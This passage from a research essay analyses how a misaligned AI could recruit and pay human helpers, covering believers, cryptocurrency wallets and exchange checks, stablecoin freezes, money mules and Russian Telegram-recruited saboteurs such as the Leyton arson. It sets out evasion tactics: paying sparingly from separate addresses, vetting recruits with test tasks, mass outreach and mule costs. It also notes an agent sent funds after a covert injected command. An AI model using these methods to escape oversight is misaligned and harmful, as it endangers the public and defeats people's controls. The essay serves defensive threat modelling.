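and the average number it gains is *a*/*b*. Let *a* be one in a thousand. If one person in a hundred reports, the AI gains 0.1 helpers on average, and its chance of reaching five is about one in 160,000. If only one in ten thousand reports, it gains ten on average and reaches five 62% of the time. Devotion is equally rare in both cases.

Nobody has measured *b*. It is probably low for a popular chatbot, because people choose to talk to it, and a long friendly conversation doesn't feel like being approached by a stranger. It should be much higher for an unsolicited message that asks for something illegal.

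Unreliable helpers also hurt some plans more than others. Suppose that each of five helpers has an independent 50% chance of dropping out, roughly the rate among Lopez's accounts. All five stay only 3% of the time, but at least one stays 97% of the time. Dropouts would therefore usually ruin a plan that needs all five to act on the same day, but not one that needs any one of them to keep a server running.

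Most of the users Lopez described could do little for their chatbots except post, but a believer with access to a developer's systems could do much more. People who work on AI can also become believers. In 2022 Google put Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient, on leave for breaking confidentiality, and later dismissed him. Lemoine acted openly, but a less candid engineer might have been able to help the system secretly.

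The evidence suggests that a few believers are enough for work any adult can do, such as renting a server or opening an account. An AI that needed help with work requiring secrecy or special access would have to be lucky in who became attached to it.

### Measures that reach an unpaid helper

Since these helpers' identities are genuine, the useful measures address their conversations with the AI and what they do for it. Developers can make models less likely to flatter users or encourage their delusions. Wu recounts that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it made the model too agreeable. That September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Activity among the accounts Lopez studied dropped after GPT-4o was removed, which suggests that such changes can make a large difference, although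 she had no comparison group and some of those users may have been losing interest anyway.

Outsiders also need to test the models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, notes that little is known about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users. But a developer can change only its own models. Seeds and spores also work on other companies' systems, and an AI that had escaped its developer's control would not receive its updates.

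Unlike a bank, the company that runs a chatbot can see its conversations with users, the only record in which an AI's request to a helper would appear. Monitoring those conversations raises privacy objections and produces many false alarms. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Suppose that one in a million, or 800 people, is ready to do something dangerous for a chatbot. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 720 of these people and about 800,000 others, so reviewers would examine about 1,100 accounts for each real case. A narrower filter, which looks for a chatbot asking someone to buy, carry or open something, would produce fewer false alarms but would miss someone like Chail, who proposed the act himself. No company can monitor a model that runs on a user's own computer.

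Supporting users intrudes less on their privacy. People in Lopez's accounts often recovered when something from outside interrupted the conversation, such as a lie too blatant to accept or another AI that disagreed. She advises users to keep friends who will tell them when they have gone too far, and asks everyone else not to mock users. One user wrote that they now talked almost only to AI because of bullying on a ChatGPT forum. A helper who has someone to confide in is also more likely to reveal a plan. Companies can make a model's retirement less painful by giving notice and storing its weights, as Anthropic has committed to do. Users then have less reason to think of retirement as a killing.

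A person who breaks into a building or hacks a company for a chatbot commits the same offence as one who does it for money, whatever they believe about the AI. Helpers usually cannot be prosecuted before that point, because posting a persona's manifesto, signing a petition and sending bitcoin to a bot's owner are all lawful. Prosecution also deters believers less than hired helpers, who can compare the likely sentence with the pay.

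## Paying helpers in cryptocurrency, and the checks where it becomes cash

A believer may help an AI for free, but hired helpers and people who rent out their identities want money. An AI can't open a bank account in its own name, but it can pay in cryptocurrency. Few landlords accept cryptocurrency, so the helper needs an off-ramp, a service such as an exchange that turns it into ordinary money.

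Suppose an AI agent pays a helper $400 a month to collect parcels, and the helper puts the money towards the rent.

| Step | Who handles it | Whose identity they check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent creates a wallet | The agent alone | Nobody's |
| A customer pays the agent for some work | The blockchain network | Nobody's |
| The agent sends $400 to the helper's wallet | The blockchain network | Nobody's |
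| The helper sells the $400 for ordinary money | An exchange | The helper's |
| The exchange pays the helper's bank account | The exchange and the bank | The helper's |
| The helper pays the rent | The bank | The helper's |

The exchange is the first to ask anyone for a passport, and it asks the helper.

### A key instead of a bank account

A program can create a cryptocurrency wallet in a fraction of a second, without the approval a bank account requires. The wallet consists of a private key (a very large random number) and an address calculated from it. To send money, the program signs a message with the private key. Computers on the network check that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough money, then add the transfer to the blockchain, a public ledger of which each computer keeps a copy. The signature proves only that the sender had the key, which a program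 can hold as easily as a person can.

Some users leave their keys with a company, which can refuse to make a payment. Regulators call a wallet "unhosted" if the user, rather than a company, keeps the key.

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes toolkits that let developers give an agent a wallet. To test whether a model could copy itself, evaluators have asked it to set up a Bitcoin wallet. One agent, Lobstar Wilde, sent somebody $450,000 worth of tokens while trying to tip $100. Another, AIxbt, sent $100,000 to an attacker who had covertly given it a command. Unlike Truth Terminal, whose owner managed its wallet, these agents could apparently send money themselves.

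Bitcoin's price moves too much for a helper who has to pay a fixed rent. Stablecoins such as USDC and Tether's USDT solve this problem because the issuer promises to keep each token at a steady value, nearly always one US dollar, and holds reserves to back the promise. The issuer also has powers over the tokens that nobody has over bitcoin.

### Payments between programs

Agents also need to pay for data, software services and computing time, often a cent or less at a time. Cards are poorly suited to such small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives Stripe's standard American rate as 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee on a one-cent purchase would be more than 30 cents. An AI could easily afford the $11.90 fee on the helper's $400, but it has no card account in its own name.

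Several companies have built payment systems for agents. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists x402 from Coinbase, the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo Labs, the Agent Payments Protocol from Google and the Trusted Agent Protocol from Visa. Of these, x402 carries by far the most traffic. It works as follows:

1. The agent asks a website for something, such as a weather forecast.
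2. The site replies with "Payment Required", an old and long unused web status code numbered 402, and states its price.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount, usually in USDC, and sends its request again with the authorisation attached.
4. A company called a facilitator verifies the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
5. The site delivers the forecast.

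None of these steps requires the seller to know who the buyer is. The messages stay off the blockchain, so the ledger shows only an authorised USDC transfer like any other, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, the main blockchain for this traffic, over 280 days to June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or money circulated within a closed group, and another 64% passed between wallets that appeared to be linked. Together these payments made up 54% of the value, so at most $20.3 million was genuine trade. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service listed in the x402 protocol's catalogue.

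Ling and colleagues could give only such a wide range because the ledger doesn't record who controls a wallet. A company that legitimately funds wallets for thousands of customers' agents looks much like one operator with thousands of wallets of its own. Regular timing doesn't distinguish them either, since honest agents also run on schedules. Marino and Juels hope that investigators can learn to recognise agents by the "signatures" their transactions leave. The x402 study suggests that this will be difficult, and even a reliable method would show only that software had made the payment, not whether it was acting on its owner's instructions.

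### Guaranteed pay from a stranger

A worker has good reason to distrust an unknown client who pays in cryptocurrency, so RentAHuman holds the client's money until the job is done. Marino and Juels worry that an AI could do the same without a company by using a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money and releases it once set conditions are met. The client can't withdraw the offer after the work is done, and in most cases nobody can delete the program, so an offer could remain open after the AI that made it is gone. A helper wouldn't need to know who the client was or that it was an AI.

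The guarantee is weaker when the work is physical. A smart contract can confirm that a payment arrived or that a password opens a file, but not that somebody collected a parcel. For that it has to rely on an "oracle", an outside source that reports what happened, and the worker has to trust whoever runs the oracle.

Payment in cryptocurrency may also put ordinary workers off. That could be one reason so few of RentAHuman's early users connected a wallet, though many of their profiles may have been idle anyway.

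### What an exchange can find out

When the helper opens an exchange account, the exchange runs much the same KYC check as a bank, and the helper passes. Some organisers buy verified accounts from other people, but a helper who wants to pay their own rent doesn't need one.

The exchange also screens for sanctions by comparing its customers' names, and the addresses they deal with, against official lists. This works well against known parties, but it doesn't catch a misaligned AI that nobody has noticed or a helper without a record, because neither is on the lists.

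Specialist firms also trace payments by labeling addresses that belong to exchanges, illegal markets or known thieves and following the transfers between them. An exchange can then see that a deposit came from a theft several transfers earlier. The $400 may therefore be traceable to a crime if the AI stole the money, but not if it earned the money by writing software.

An exchange that still finds the deposits odd can ask where they come from. The helper can reply that an online client pays them to collect parcels. This answer is true but incomplete, and a deceived hire believes it.

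The Travel Rule requires companies that transfer virtual assets to obtain, hold and pass on details of the sender and the recipient, as banks do for wire transfers. When a payment goes from one exchange to another, the receiving exchange learns the name of the other's customer and can check it. When the payment comes from an unhosted wallet, no company supplies the sender's name, so the helper's exchange has to rely on what the helper tells it.

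These checks work much better once somebody has identified a single helper. The blockchain shows every payment an address has ever made, whereas bank records show an investigator only one customer's dealings. If the AI pays 20 helpers from one address and one of them goes to the police, the police immediately have the addresses of the other 19. If 60% of those 19 cash out at exchanges that answer legal requests, the police can identify about 11 of them.

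An AI could use separate addresses, but the transfers that fund them are also public. Investigators would have to link the addresses, which takes more work and gives less certain results than if the AI used only one.

### Freezing the money

The issuer of a stablecoin can usually freeze an address so that its tokens can't move, and some issuers can destroy the tokens and issue replacements to the rightful owner. Unlike an exchange's identity check, a freeze can apply directly to the AI's own wallet, and it doesn't need the helper's cooperation.

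To freeze a stablecoin wallet, the issuer needs its address. Someone has to connect the wallet to wrongdoing and persuade the issuer to act before the money moves on. The issuer also has to be willing, and a group that launders money can issue its own stablecoin. Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including $37 million from North Korean thefts, according to a report by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering (FATF, 2026). After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, Huione launched its own dollar stablecoin, which it advertised as immune to freezing.

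The frozen sum equals about 0.7% of the laundered total, though other money may have been frozen as well. Still, the group's decision to issue its own currency suggests that the freeze hurt. A helper paid in such a token also has to find somebody willing to exchange it for money a landlord will accept.

If an issuer freezes the address of a deceived hire, the hire loses a month's pay for work they did honestly. This is an argument for freezing only the AI's wallet when investigators can tell it apart from the helpers' wallets.

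### The American rules

The GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025, makes freezing a legal duty for American issuers of payment stablecoins. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), from the Treasury's financial crime bureau (FinCEN) and its sanctions office (OFAC), explains that the Act treats these issuers as financial institutions. They must run an anti-money-laundering programme, report suspicious transactions, identify their account holders and comply with sanctions. They must also be technically able to block, freeze and reject transactions, and must obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens.

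Much of this is not yet in force. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its final rule on 21 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 18 January 2027, and from that date nobody may issue a payment stablecoin without federal or state authorisation. Exchanges and similar businesses have until 18 July 2028 to stop dealing in stablecoins that don't comply, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).

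The OCC rule doesn't cover money laundering or sanctions (National Law Review, *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule, Establishing a Federal Framework*, 2026). FinCEN and OFAC proposed rules on those in April 2026 but had not finalized them by 5 November (Mayer Brown, *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking*, 2026). The Treasury wants them to take effect 12 months after it issues the final rules (Morrison Foerster, *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, 2026), so they can't bind issuers before November 2027 unless the Treasury shortens that period. Issuers can already freeze tokens, as the Huione case shows.

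The proposal on customer identification matters most for an AI that pays helpers. FinCEN and the banking agencies published it in June 2026, and it would require issuers to identify only their direct customers, meaning people who buy tokens from the issuer or redeem them there. *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the agencies considered requiring checks on everyone who holds a token and preliminarily rejected this as unfeasible. Their reasoning seems sound, since a token can change hands thousands of times without its issuer taking part, and checking every holder would make holding a stablecoin much like having a bank account. But under this rule neither the agent nor the helper need ever become the issuer's customer, so the issuer could freeze the agent's wallet without knowing whose it was.

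American exchanges have to identify their own customers whatever happens to these proposals. The US Travel Rule covers transfers of $3,000 or more, which is over seven times the helper's monthly pay.

### The European rules

Since 30 December 2024, exchanges in the EU have had to send the names of both parties with every transfer, however small. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from an unhosted wallet, the exchange also has to establish whether the wallet belongs to that customer. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation requires exchanges and stablecoin issuers to hold a licence, and another regulation will ban anonymous accounts at exchanges from July 2027.

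These rules are stricter than the American ones but would probably treat the helper the same way. A monthly payment of $400 falls below the €1,000 limit. Even above it, a helper who was paid in their own wallet can truthfully show that they own it. That check doesn't cover the AI's earlier payment into the wallet.

### Laws on paper and in practice

How strict an off-ramp is depends on the country that supervises it. FATF rates countries on how well their laws meet its standards for virtual assets. By April 2026, it had rated 149 jurisdictions: one fully compliant, 51 largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 non-compliant.

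Laws implementing the Travel Rule have spread quickly. In FATF's 2026 survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83%) had passed one, up from 85 of 117 (73%) the year before. Part of the rise in the share comes from the smaller number of jurisdictions counted. If the total had stayed at 117, the share would be 78%.

Enforcement lags much further behind. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a law, 55 had taken no supervisory or enforcement action on the Travel Rule. FATF describes this as "almost half" in its summary, but it is 60%. That leaves 36 that had acted, out of 205 in FATF's worldwide network. Some of the others ban the business altogether, and some passed their laws only recently. The survey answers are self-reported, and FATF did not verify them.

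Exchanges also serve customers outside the countries that supervise them. FATF describes offshore platforms that lower their identity requirements to attract customers, and can charge less because they spend less on compliance. Some reach the regulated system through accounts at licensed exchanges, where they pose as ordinary retail customers. The licensed exchange has then verified one person, while thousands of unverified customers may be trading through the account. It can detect this if it checks trading volume, because such an account trades far more than a private individual would.

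Regulators know least about direct transfers between unhosted wallets, such as the AI's payment to the helper. Of 66 jurisdictions that rated these transfers for risk, 58 called them high-risk, but only 31 of 133 jurisdictions said they collected and assessed data on the transfers. FATF has given up publishing definitive figures on their scale because the companies that measure it disagree so much.

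### Tracing without recovery

In 2025 North Korean hackers stole $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit, the largest theft of virtual assets on record. The theft is a good test of tracing because it was closely watched, and investigators had the victim's cooperation, a known culprit and a public ledger. According to FATF figures from that summer, reproduced in Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks*, 3.8% of the money, or about $55 million, was recovered.

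This is less damning than it looks, because authorities recover very little criminal money of any kind. Europol estimated in 2016 that EU states confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one concerns a single theft a few months after it happened and the other covers all crime over several years. The Bybit thieves also have the backing of a patient government with a large laundering network, which an AI with a handful of helpers would lack, at least at first.

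More importantly, tracing usually starts with a loss. Bybit knew within hours that its money was gone. If an AI earns $5,000 from honest software work and spends it on a dozen helpers, there is no victim to report it and no stolen money to trace. Comsure's page also lists about $51 billion in blockchain fraud and scams for 2024. Paying twelve helpers $400 a month would cost $57,600 a year, roughly a millionth of that. An exchange that sets its alerts to catch that fraud will probably never review the helpers' wages.

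The checks where cryptocurrency becomes cash therefore work best against an AI that steals, moves large sums or pays everyone from the same address, but they offer little protection against one that earns its money and spends sparingly.

### Spending without cashing out

Some payments never pass through an off-ramp. An agent can already buy data and software services with stablecoins, and *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* lists Amazon's Bedrock, Cloudflare and Stripe among the large platforms that have integrated the x402 payment protocol. A supplier may not know or care that the buyer is an AI. Marino and Juels consider access to cryptocurrency a dangerous capability in itself, because it's a step towards buying the computing power an AI would need to copy itself.

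This market is small for now. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 offers on Base in the x402 catalogue but only 811 distinct recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned as much as $10. About half of the advertised websites still responded with a request for payment. An AI could pay for some of its own needs this way but could hardly run a large operation.

A helper has less choice than the AI about converting cryptocurrency to cash, because people have to pay for rent, food and electricity. Identity checks at the off-ramp, where cryptocurrency becomes cash, therefore mainly affect human helpers. An AI that wanted only computing time might pay for it in cryptocurrency and never face an identity check, unless the seller asked who was buying.

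Marino and Juels propose controls that apply earlier, such as spending limits for agents, wallets that need a second signature from a person, and human approval of unusual payments. They admit that an agent might talk a person into approving without thinking. These measures suit an agent whose developer gave it a wallet, but an agent that creates its own wallet doesn't have to adopt any of them.

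Sceptics of Marino and Juels's argument reply that blockchains are more transparent than their reputation suggests, that exchanges can identify people, and that the harms are familiar ones with a new culprit. The first two points are right about money that passes through a careful exchange. On the third, Marino and Juels answer that agents work at a scale people can't match and may pursue goals nobody gave them. Human criminals have also paid strangers in cryptocurrency, but even one who stays hidden has a passport and a bank account somewhere, and usually wants to spend the money there in the end. A misaligned AI has neither, so the usual strategy of waiting for the culprit where cryptocurrency becomes cash will catch only its helpers.

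### Money mules

A money mule moves money through their own account for someone else, knowingly or not. A helper who earns $400 and spends it on rent isn't a mule. An AI would need mules if it had to pay somebody who accepts only bank transfers, such as a warehouse owner.

Mules are common. In an operation between June and November 2023, Europol and police in 26 countries identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules per recruiter, and arrested 1,013 people. The true ratio could be higher or lower, since the count includes only people whom banks and police found, and recruiters take more care to stay hidden.

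Mule recruiters advertise easy jobs "processing payments" from home, approach students on social media, or ask favours of people they have courted online. They do all of this in writing or on calls, where they can pretend to be someone else. FATF describes criminals who used invented profiles and deepfake video interviews to win job applicants' trust, then stole over $1 million in virtual assets from them. A fake employer could recruit mules in the same way.

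The FBI divides money mules into those who don't know they are helping a crime, those who ignore obvious warning signs, and those who take part willingly. Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of each group. The transfers look the same in all three cases, and mules who are caught have good reason to claim ignorance. The first group is the most useful to an AI, because people who don't suspect a crime have no reason to report one.

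Banks look for accounts where money arrives and leaves again quickly, but they often learn about a mule because a fraud victim complains and the victim's bank asks for the money back. If an AI earned its money honestly, no victim complains, and the bank has to rely on the pattern alone. That pattern is hard to see when the sums are small and the mule also receives a salary and pays bills from the account.

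Mules are expensive, however. The money sits in the mule's own account, and an AI can't sue a mule who keeps it. A smart contract is no help, since it has no control over a bank account. If a mule takes a share *p* as commission, and a share *l* of all payments disappears through theft or blocked accounts, then delivering an amount *Y* requires the AI to send

*Y* / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *l*))

With a 10% commission and 20% of payments lost, both illustrative figures, paying a $10,000 warehouse bill costs about $13,900. That would be ruinous for a business, but might not be for an AI with one important bill. The AI could reduce the losses by first sending each new mule a small payment, but this would take more time and more people would know about the arrangement.

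The mule also leaves more records than a helper who only collects parcels. The mule's bank has their name, their address and the name of whoever received the money. In Britain, a bank can put a six-year marker on a mule's record, which makes it hard to open another account. The mule can tell the police about the chat account that gave the instructions, and the exchange can supply the address that sent the cryptocurrency, but neither includes a person's name.

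## Saboteurs recruited online by hidden handlers

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments have accused Russian intelligence services of hiring strangers over the messaging app Telegram to photograph sites, paint slogans and set fire to buildings. The handler who gives the orders uses an invented name and usually stays abroad. A misaligned AI that hired people by chat would work in much the same way, so these cases are the closest human parallel.

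The services had a similar reason to look for helpers, because European countries had expelled hundreds of Russian officers who worked under diplomatic cover. This left Moscow with fewer people of its own in Europe. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, former recruiters for the mercenary group Wagner now look for Europeans who need money. In October 2026, Sahuquillo's *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* described the recruiting of students over Telegram.

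### Counting the incidents

*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) gives the fullest public count, by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC. It lists 151 incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, including 31 in Poland and 20 in France. The Associated Press counts only incidents that Western officials link to Russia, its proxies or Belarus. Its total had reached at least 145, according to Ukrinform's *Russia wants to drain Europe's resources with its sabotage actions*. The Kremlin's spokesman told the Associated Press that Russia had no connection with the campaign.

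The Associated Press's *Russia is trying to overwhelm Europe with its sabotage campaign* (2025) counts one arson or explosives plot in 2023, 26 in 2024 and six in 2025 up to December. Slow investigations may explain part of the drop in 2025. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT and GLOBSEC added to their list in February 2026, 20 dated from 2024.

It is also unclear how many plots fail. In an earlier edition of the ICCT count, 89 of 110 operations went ahead and security services foiled the other 21, according to Hvylya's *110 sabotage acts in three years*. But security services say they have stopped more attacks than have succeeded, according to Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe*. Both could be true, because the services may never disclose some of the plots they stop, but outsiders can't check.

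### Who took the work, and what they knew

ICCT and GLOBSEC have information on 172 perpetrators. About 95% had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and all but one acted at least partly for money. Eleven were under 18, and 44 had a criminal record. The largest group came from former Soviet states and lived elsewhere in Europe, and its members were often refugees, unemployed or in debt. About half of the perpetrators travelled to the target country for the job, most of them for a few hundred euros.

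*Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) analysed 145 of these people and found that more than a third took part in several operations, so the term "disposable" agents, which newspapers often use, is only partly right.

Handlers who never meet their recruits can't inspect their passports, but they don't need to because they can judge recruits by how they perform on test tasks. Euronews (2025) reports that operatives are believed to watch who regularly likes and comments on posts in pro-Russian channels. They then offer a small paid task and, if it goes well, harder tasks for more pay. Jauns.lv's *Kas ir cilvēki, kuri izpilda Maskavas pasūtījumus?* describes an Estonian case in which a Moldovan, Ivans Čihajals, first had to burn a village shop as a test. His next target was the Tallinn restaurant Slava Ukraina. An AI could vet its human helpers the same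 way.

Recruits often did not know who employed them, or were mistaken about it. Čihajals took his cousin along to the restaurant without telling him about the Russian connection. Luis Alfonso Murillo, a Colombian former soldier, wanted to fight for Ukraine and joined a Facebook group for volunteers. There, a man calling himself "Dios" offered him "special tasks" in Europe instead. Fakti.bg's *How a Cuban dance teacher organized sabotage for Russia*, which relays an investigation led by the broadcaster DW, reports that Dios arranged Murillo's flights and lodging remotely and that the two never met. Police arrested Murillo near a Romanian waste plant he had been told to burn. He said he had not intended to set the fire and did not know who he was working for.

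Other handlers posed as people the recruit would want to help. One network of Telegram channels pretended to belong to the British far right and offered £100 for a video of vandalism against a mosque and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. ICCT and GLOBSEC classed 26 people as pro-Kremlin, the only group whose members mostly knew whom they served, and most of them also accepted payment.

### The Leyton warehouse, 2024

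The best-documented case is an arson in Leyton, east London. The judge set out the facts in her sentencing remarks, *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025).

Dylan Earl lived with his parents in Leicestershire, worked for his father and dealt cocaine. On 23 June 2023 he joined a Wagner channel on Telegram with 47 other members. He was soon writing to two accounts, Privet Bot and Lucky Strike, which offered him money for "missions". Wagner's mouthpiece on Telegram, which had over 500,000 subscribers, also published at least eight adverts in 2023 and 2024 that told Europeans to contact Privet Bot.

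On 20 March 2024 Earl offered the first job to a contact, Jake Reeves, who passed it to his friend Nii Mensah. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena found a driver through his mother. Late that evening Rose poured petrol on two warehouses and lit it, while Mensah streamed the fire to Earl. The companies inside shipped goods to Ukraine, including satellite equipment. Sixty firefighters attended, and the fire caused about £1.3 million in damage. Nobody was hurt, although the nearest flats were about five metres away.

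The men had trouble getting paid. Mensah told a probation officer that Reeves had offered him £20,000, and Reeves said he had been promised £8,000. Earl's principals thought the job was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency, far less than the two men below him said they were expecting. The men did the work even though none of them could enforce the deal, which suggests that an AI would not always need escrow or a smart contract to win a recruit's trust.

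Privet Bot then turned Earl's attention to a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair, both owned by a Russian critic of the Kremlin. Earl commissioned video of both and discussed burning them and kidnapping the owner. Police arrested him on 10 April, three weeks after the fire. They arrested Reeves and Mensah the following week, and Rose and Asmena on 1 August. The judge passed sentence on 24 October 2025.

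| Man | Part in the plot | Did he know about Wagner? | Years in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | Organised the fire, planned the Mayfair attacks | Yes, from the start | 17 |
| Jake Reeves | Recruited Mensah | Only after the fire, and then kept plotting | 12 |
| Nii Mensah | Recruited Rose and Asmena, filmed the fire | Not before the fire | 9 |
| Jakeem Rose | Lit the fire | Not before the fire | 8, plus 10 months for a knife |
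| Ugnius Asmena | Found the driver, waited in the car | Not before the fire | 7 |
| Ashton Evans | Heard about the plans and reported nothing | Yes | 9 |

Earl's term includes two years for drug dealing and Evans's includes three. The jury acquitted the driver.

The three men at the warehouse argued that a purpose they had not known about should not lengthen their sentences. The judge disagreed, comparing them to a burglar who is paid to steal a locked case and takes the risk that it holds vital medicine. Under English law a terrorist connection makes an offence more serious even if the offender was unaware of it, though she gave their ignorance some weight in mitigation. A separate provision on crimes for a foreign power applies only to offenders who knew, or ought to have known, that they were acting for one. Someone an AI hired to commit arson might therefore receive a longer sentence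 because of a plan they knew nothing about, if the plan met the legal definition of terrorism.

ICCT and GLOBSEC list Earl's group among the pro-Kremlin "believers", but the judge, who saw the evidence at trial, concluded that Earl's approval of Russia may have been role play and that his main motive was "simple and ugly greed". Three FM reports that Earl's barrister told the court a Wagner-run chatbot had "groomed" his client. The judge called Privet Bot a profile or handle and rejected the idea that it had groomed Earl. Her remarks don't establish whether a person or a program wrote its messages, but this might have made little difference to Earl, who she said "didn't mind who you were doing it for".

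The case also gives a little evidence of how often people report such approaches. Evans, who bought cocaine from Earl, received part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the fire. He told nobody, and later offered to arrange the Mayfair attack for £25,000. Reeves boasted to a close friend that he had work from Wagner. The judge mentions no one in this circle who went to the police. But Earl approached people who already bought drugs from him or wanted quick money, and others would probably have reported him more often.

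### Arrested recruits, missing handlers

Nobody has published an arrest rate for these recruits, and one can't be calculated from the available lists because they mostly include people investigators have found. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified a perpetrator, according to ICCT. Some of those incidents may have been unrelated to Russia.

Recruits are still clearly distinct from handlers. Of the 172 known perpetrators, ICCT and GLOBSEC link nine to Russian security services, and they report only one case involving the services' own operatives. The individual cases follow the same pattern.

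| Case | What happened to the recruits | Who gave the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Leyton, March 2024 | Five men jailed for the fire | Two Telegram accounts; no Russian caught |
| Romania, July 2024 | Murillo jailed for six years | "Dios", whom journalists identified |
| Estonia, January 2025 | Both cousins arrested in Italy and convicted | Russian military intelligence |
| Parcels from Germany, March 2025 | One man sentenced to 15 months, two acquitted | Intermediaries in Russian-occupied Mariupol |
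| Polish railway, November 2025 | Suspects fled to Belarus | Russian services, according to Poland |

The defendants in the German case had sent two parcels with GPS trackers towards Ukraine. Investigators believe the trackers were meant to map a delivery company's routes before a second round of parcels that would catch fire, as Simsek (2026) reports in *Ukrainian man sentenced in Germany over alleged Russian sabotage plot*. Like the errands for the birthday lunch, posting a tracker looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the next step.

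Carelessness helped the police in Leyton. Rose dropped a knife with his DNA on it, and cameras filmed the car, which was registered to the driver. Police also recovered Mensah's video, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation*. Earl deleted messages and told Evans to do the same, which kept much of their conversation from the court, but both were still convicted. Careful recruits are harder to catch, so they are underrepresented in court records. The railway saboteurs, for example, crossed into Poland for the attack and left straight afterwards.

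A recruit can also cheat the handler. Kurir's *TAJNI RAT RUSIJE U EVROPI*, a Serbian tabloid report and a weak source, describes a Ukrainian refugee in Wrocław whom a supposed Kyiv businessman had promised $4,000 to commit arson. He told investigators he had decided to back out and send a photo of a different building that had already burned down. Police arrested him as he waited for a bus to Germany. Days later, the handler's Telegram account was offering right-wing extremists $5,000 to burn migrants' shops.

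Police sometimes catch people in the middle of the chain. Earl was an organiser as well as a recruit, and Poland has upheld the convictions of Russians who recruited for Wagner. Schuurman finds that intelligence officers work through layers of handlers and intermediaries, but that poor security sometimes exposes their direct links to recruits. Such exposure helps governments name the service responsible, but not arrest the officer.

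Personhood and identity checks would not have excluded the recruits, who were real people with real documents. A rule of one verified person per Telegram account would have required someone to register Privet Bot under their own identity. A state can easily find a citizen willing to do that, while an AI would have to find someone willing to lend it their identity. The police solved the Leyton case mainly with records of physical acts, such as camera footage. Someone who rents a server for an AI leaves no such footage, only a contract in their own name that nobody has a reason to examine.

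### Where the comparison with an AI fails

A British court cannot reach a Russian handler who stays in Russia, even if he has been publicly identified. An AI has no territory of its own, and the authorities in whichever country hosts its machines could switch them off, but they would first have to realise that the handler was an AI. Attribution is already slow when the suspect is a familiar adversary, and *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, stresses that attribution determines which legal and financial tools a government can use.

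In RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), the researcher Kinga Redlowska points out that even a failed attack helps Russia, because it spreads fear and uses up police time. Russia can therefore tolerate clumsy recruits. But every arrest would hurt an AI that wanted to stay hidden, so it would do better to hire fewer people for quieter work. The European cases provide little evidence of how often helpers get caught doing that kind of work.

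Telegram's "secret chats" also hinder investigators, because only the sender and recipient can read them. A company that hosts an AI model can see the model's conversations, so it could in principle catch the model writing messages like Privet Bot's before anyone acted on them.

An AI would have an advantage in scale. Wagner's intermediaries let Russian intelligence run more operations cheaply but, according to Novinite, with less competence and secrecy. An AI could run many copies of itself and brief every recruit directly, without relying on an intermediary like Earl, who photographed his cash and drugs.

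Approaching many people at once also weakens the protection that reports to the police provide. At the earlier rates, one person in a thousand agrees to help and one in a hundred reports the approach. An AI that approached people one at a time would almost certainly be reported before it gained five helpers. If it writes to 10,000 people on the same day, it can expect ten to agree, and its chance of getting at least five is about 97%. It can also expect a hundred reports, but the Leyton fire was set less than a day after Earl made his offer to Reeves, and the police needed three weeks to arrest Earl.

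A hundred complaints about similar messages in one day would alert Telegram and the police much faster than a single fire did. Wagner mostly avoided such complaints by advertising to an audience that already sympathised with Russia and waiting for volunteers such as Earl, who made the first contact.

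## What straw purchases of guns show about buying through a proxy

The men who set fire to the Leyton warehouse needed petrol and a car, and nobody checks a customer's record before selling petrol. American gun dealers must check, but people barred from owning guns can send someone with a clean record to the shop. This is a straw purchase, in which an eligible buyer buys for someone who may not buy or who wants to stay hidden. Police and researchers have decades of data on the practice, which is also evidence of what a check can still achieve when a proxy with a clean record passes it.

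### The check at the counter

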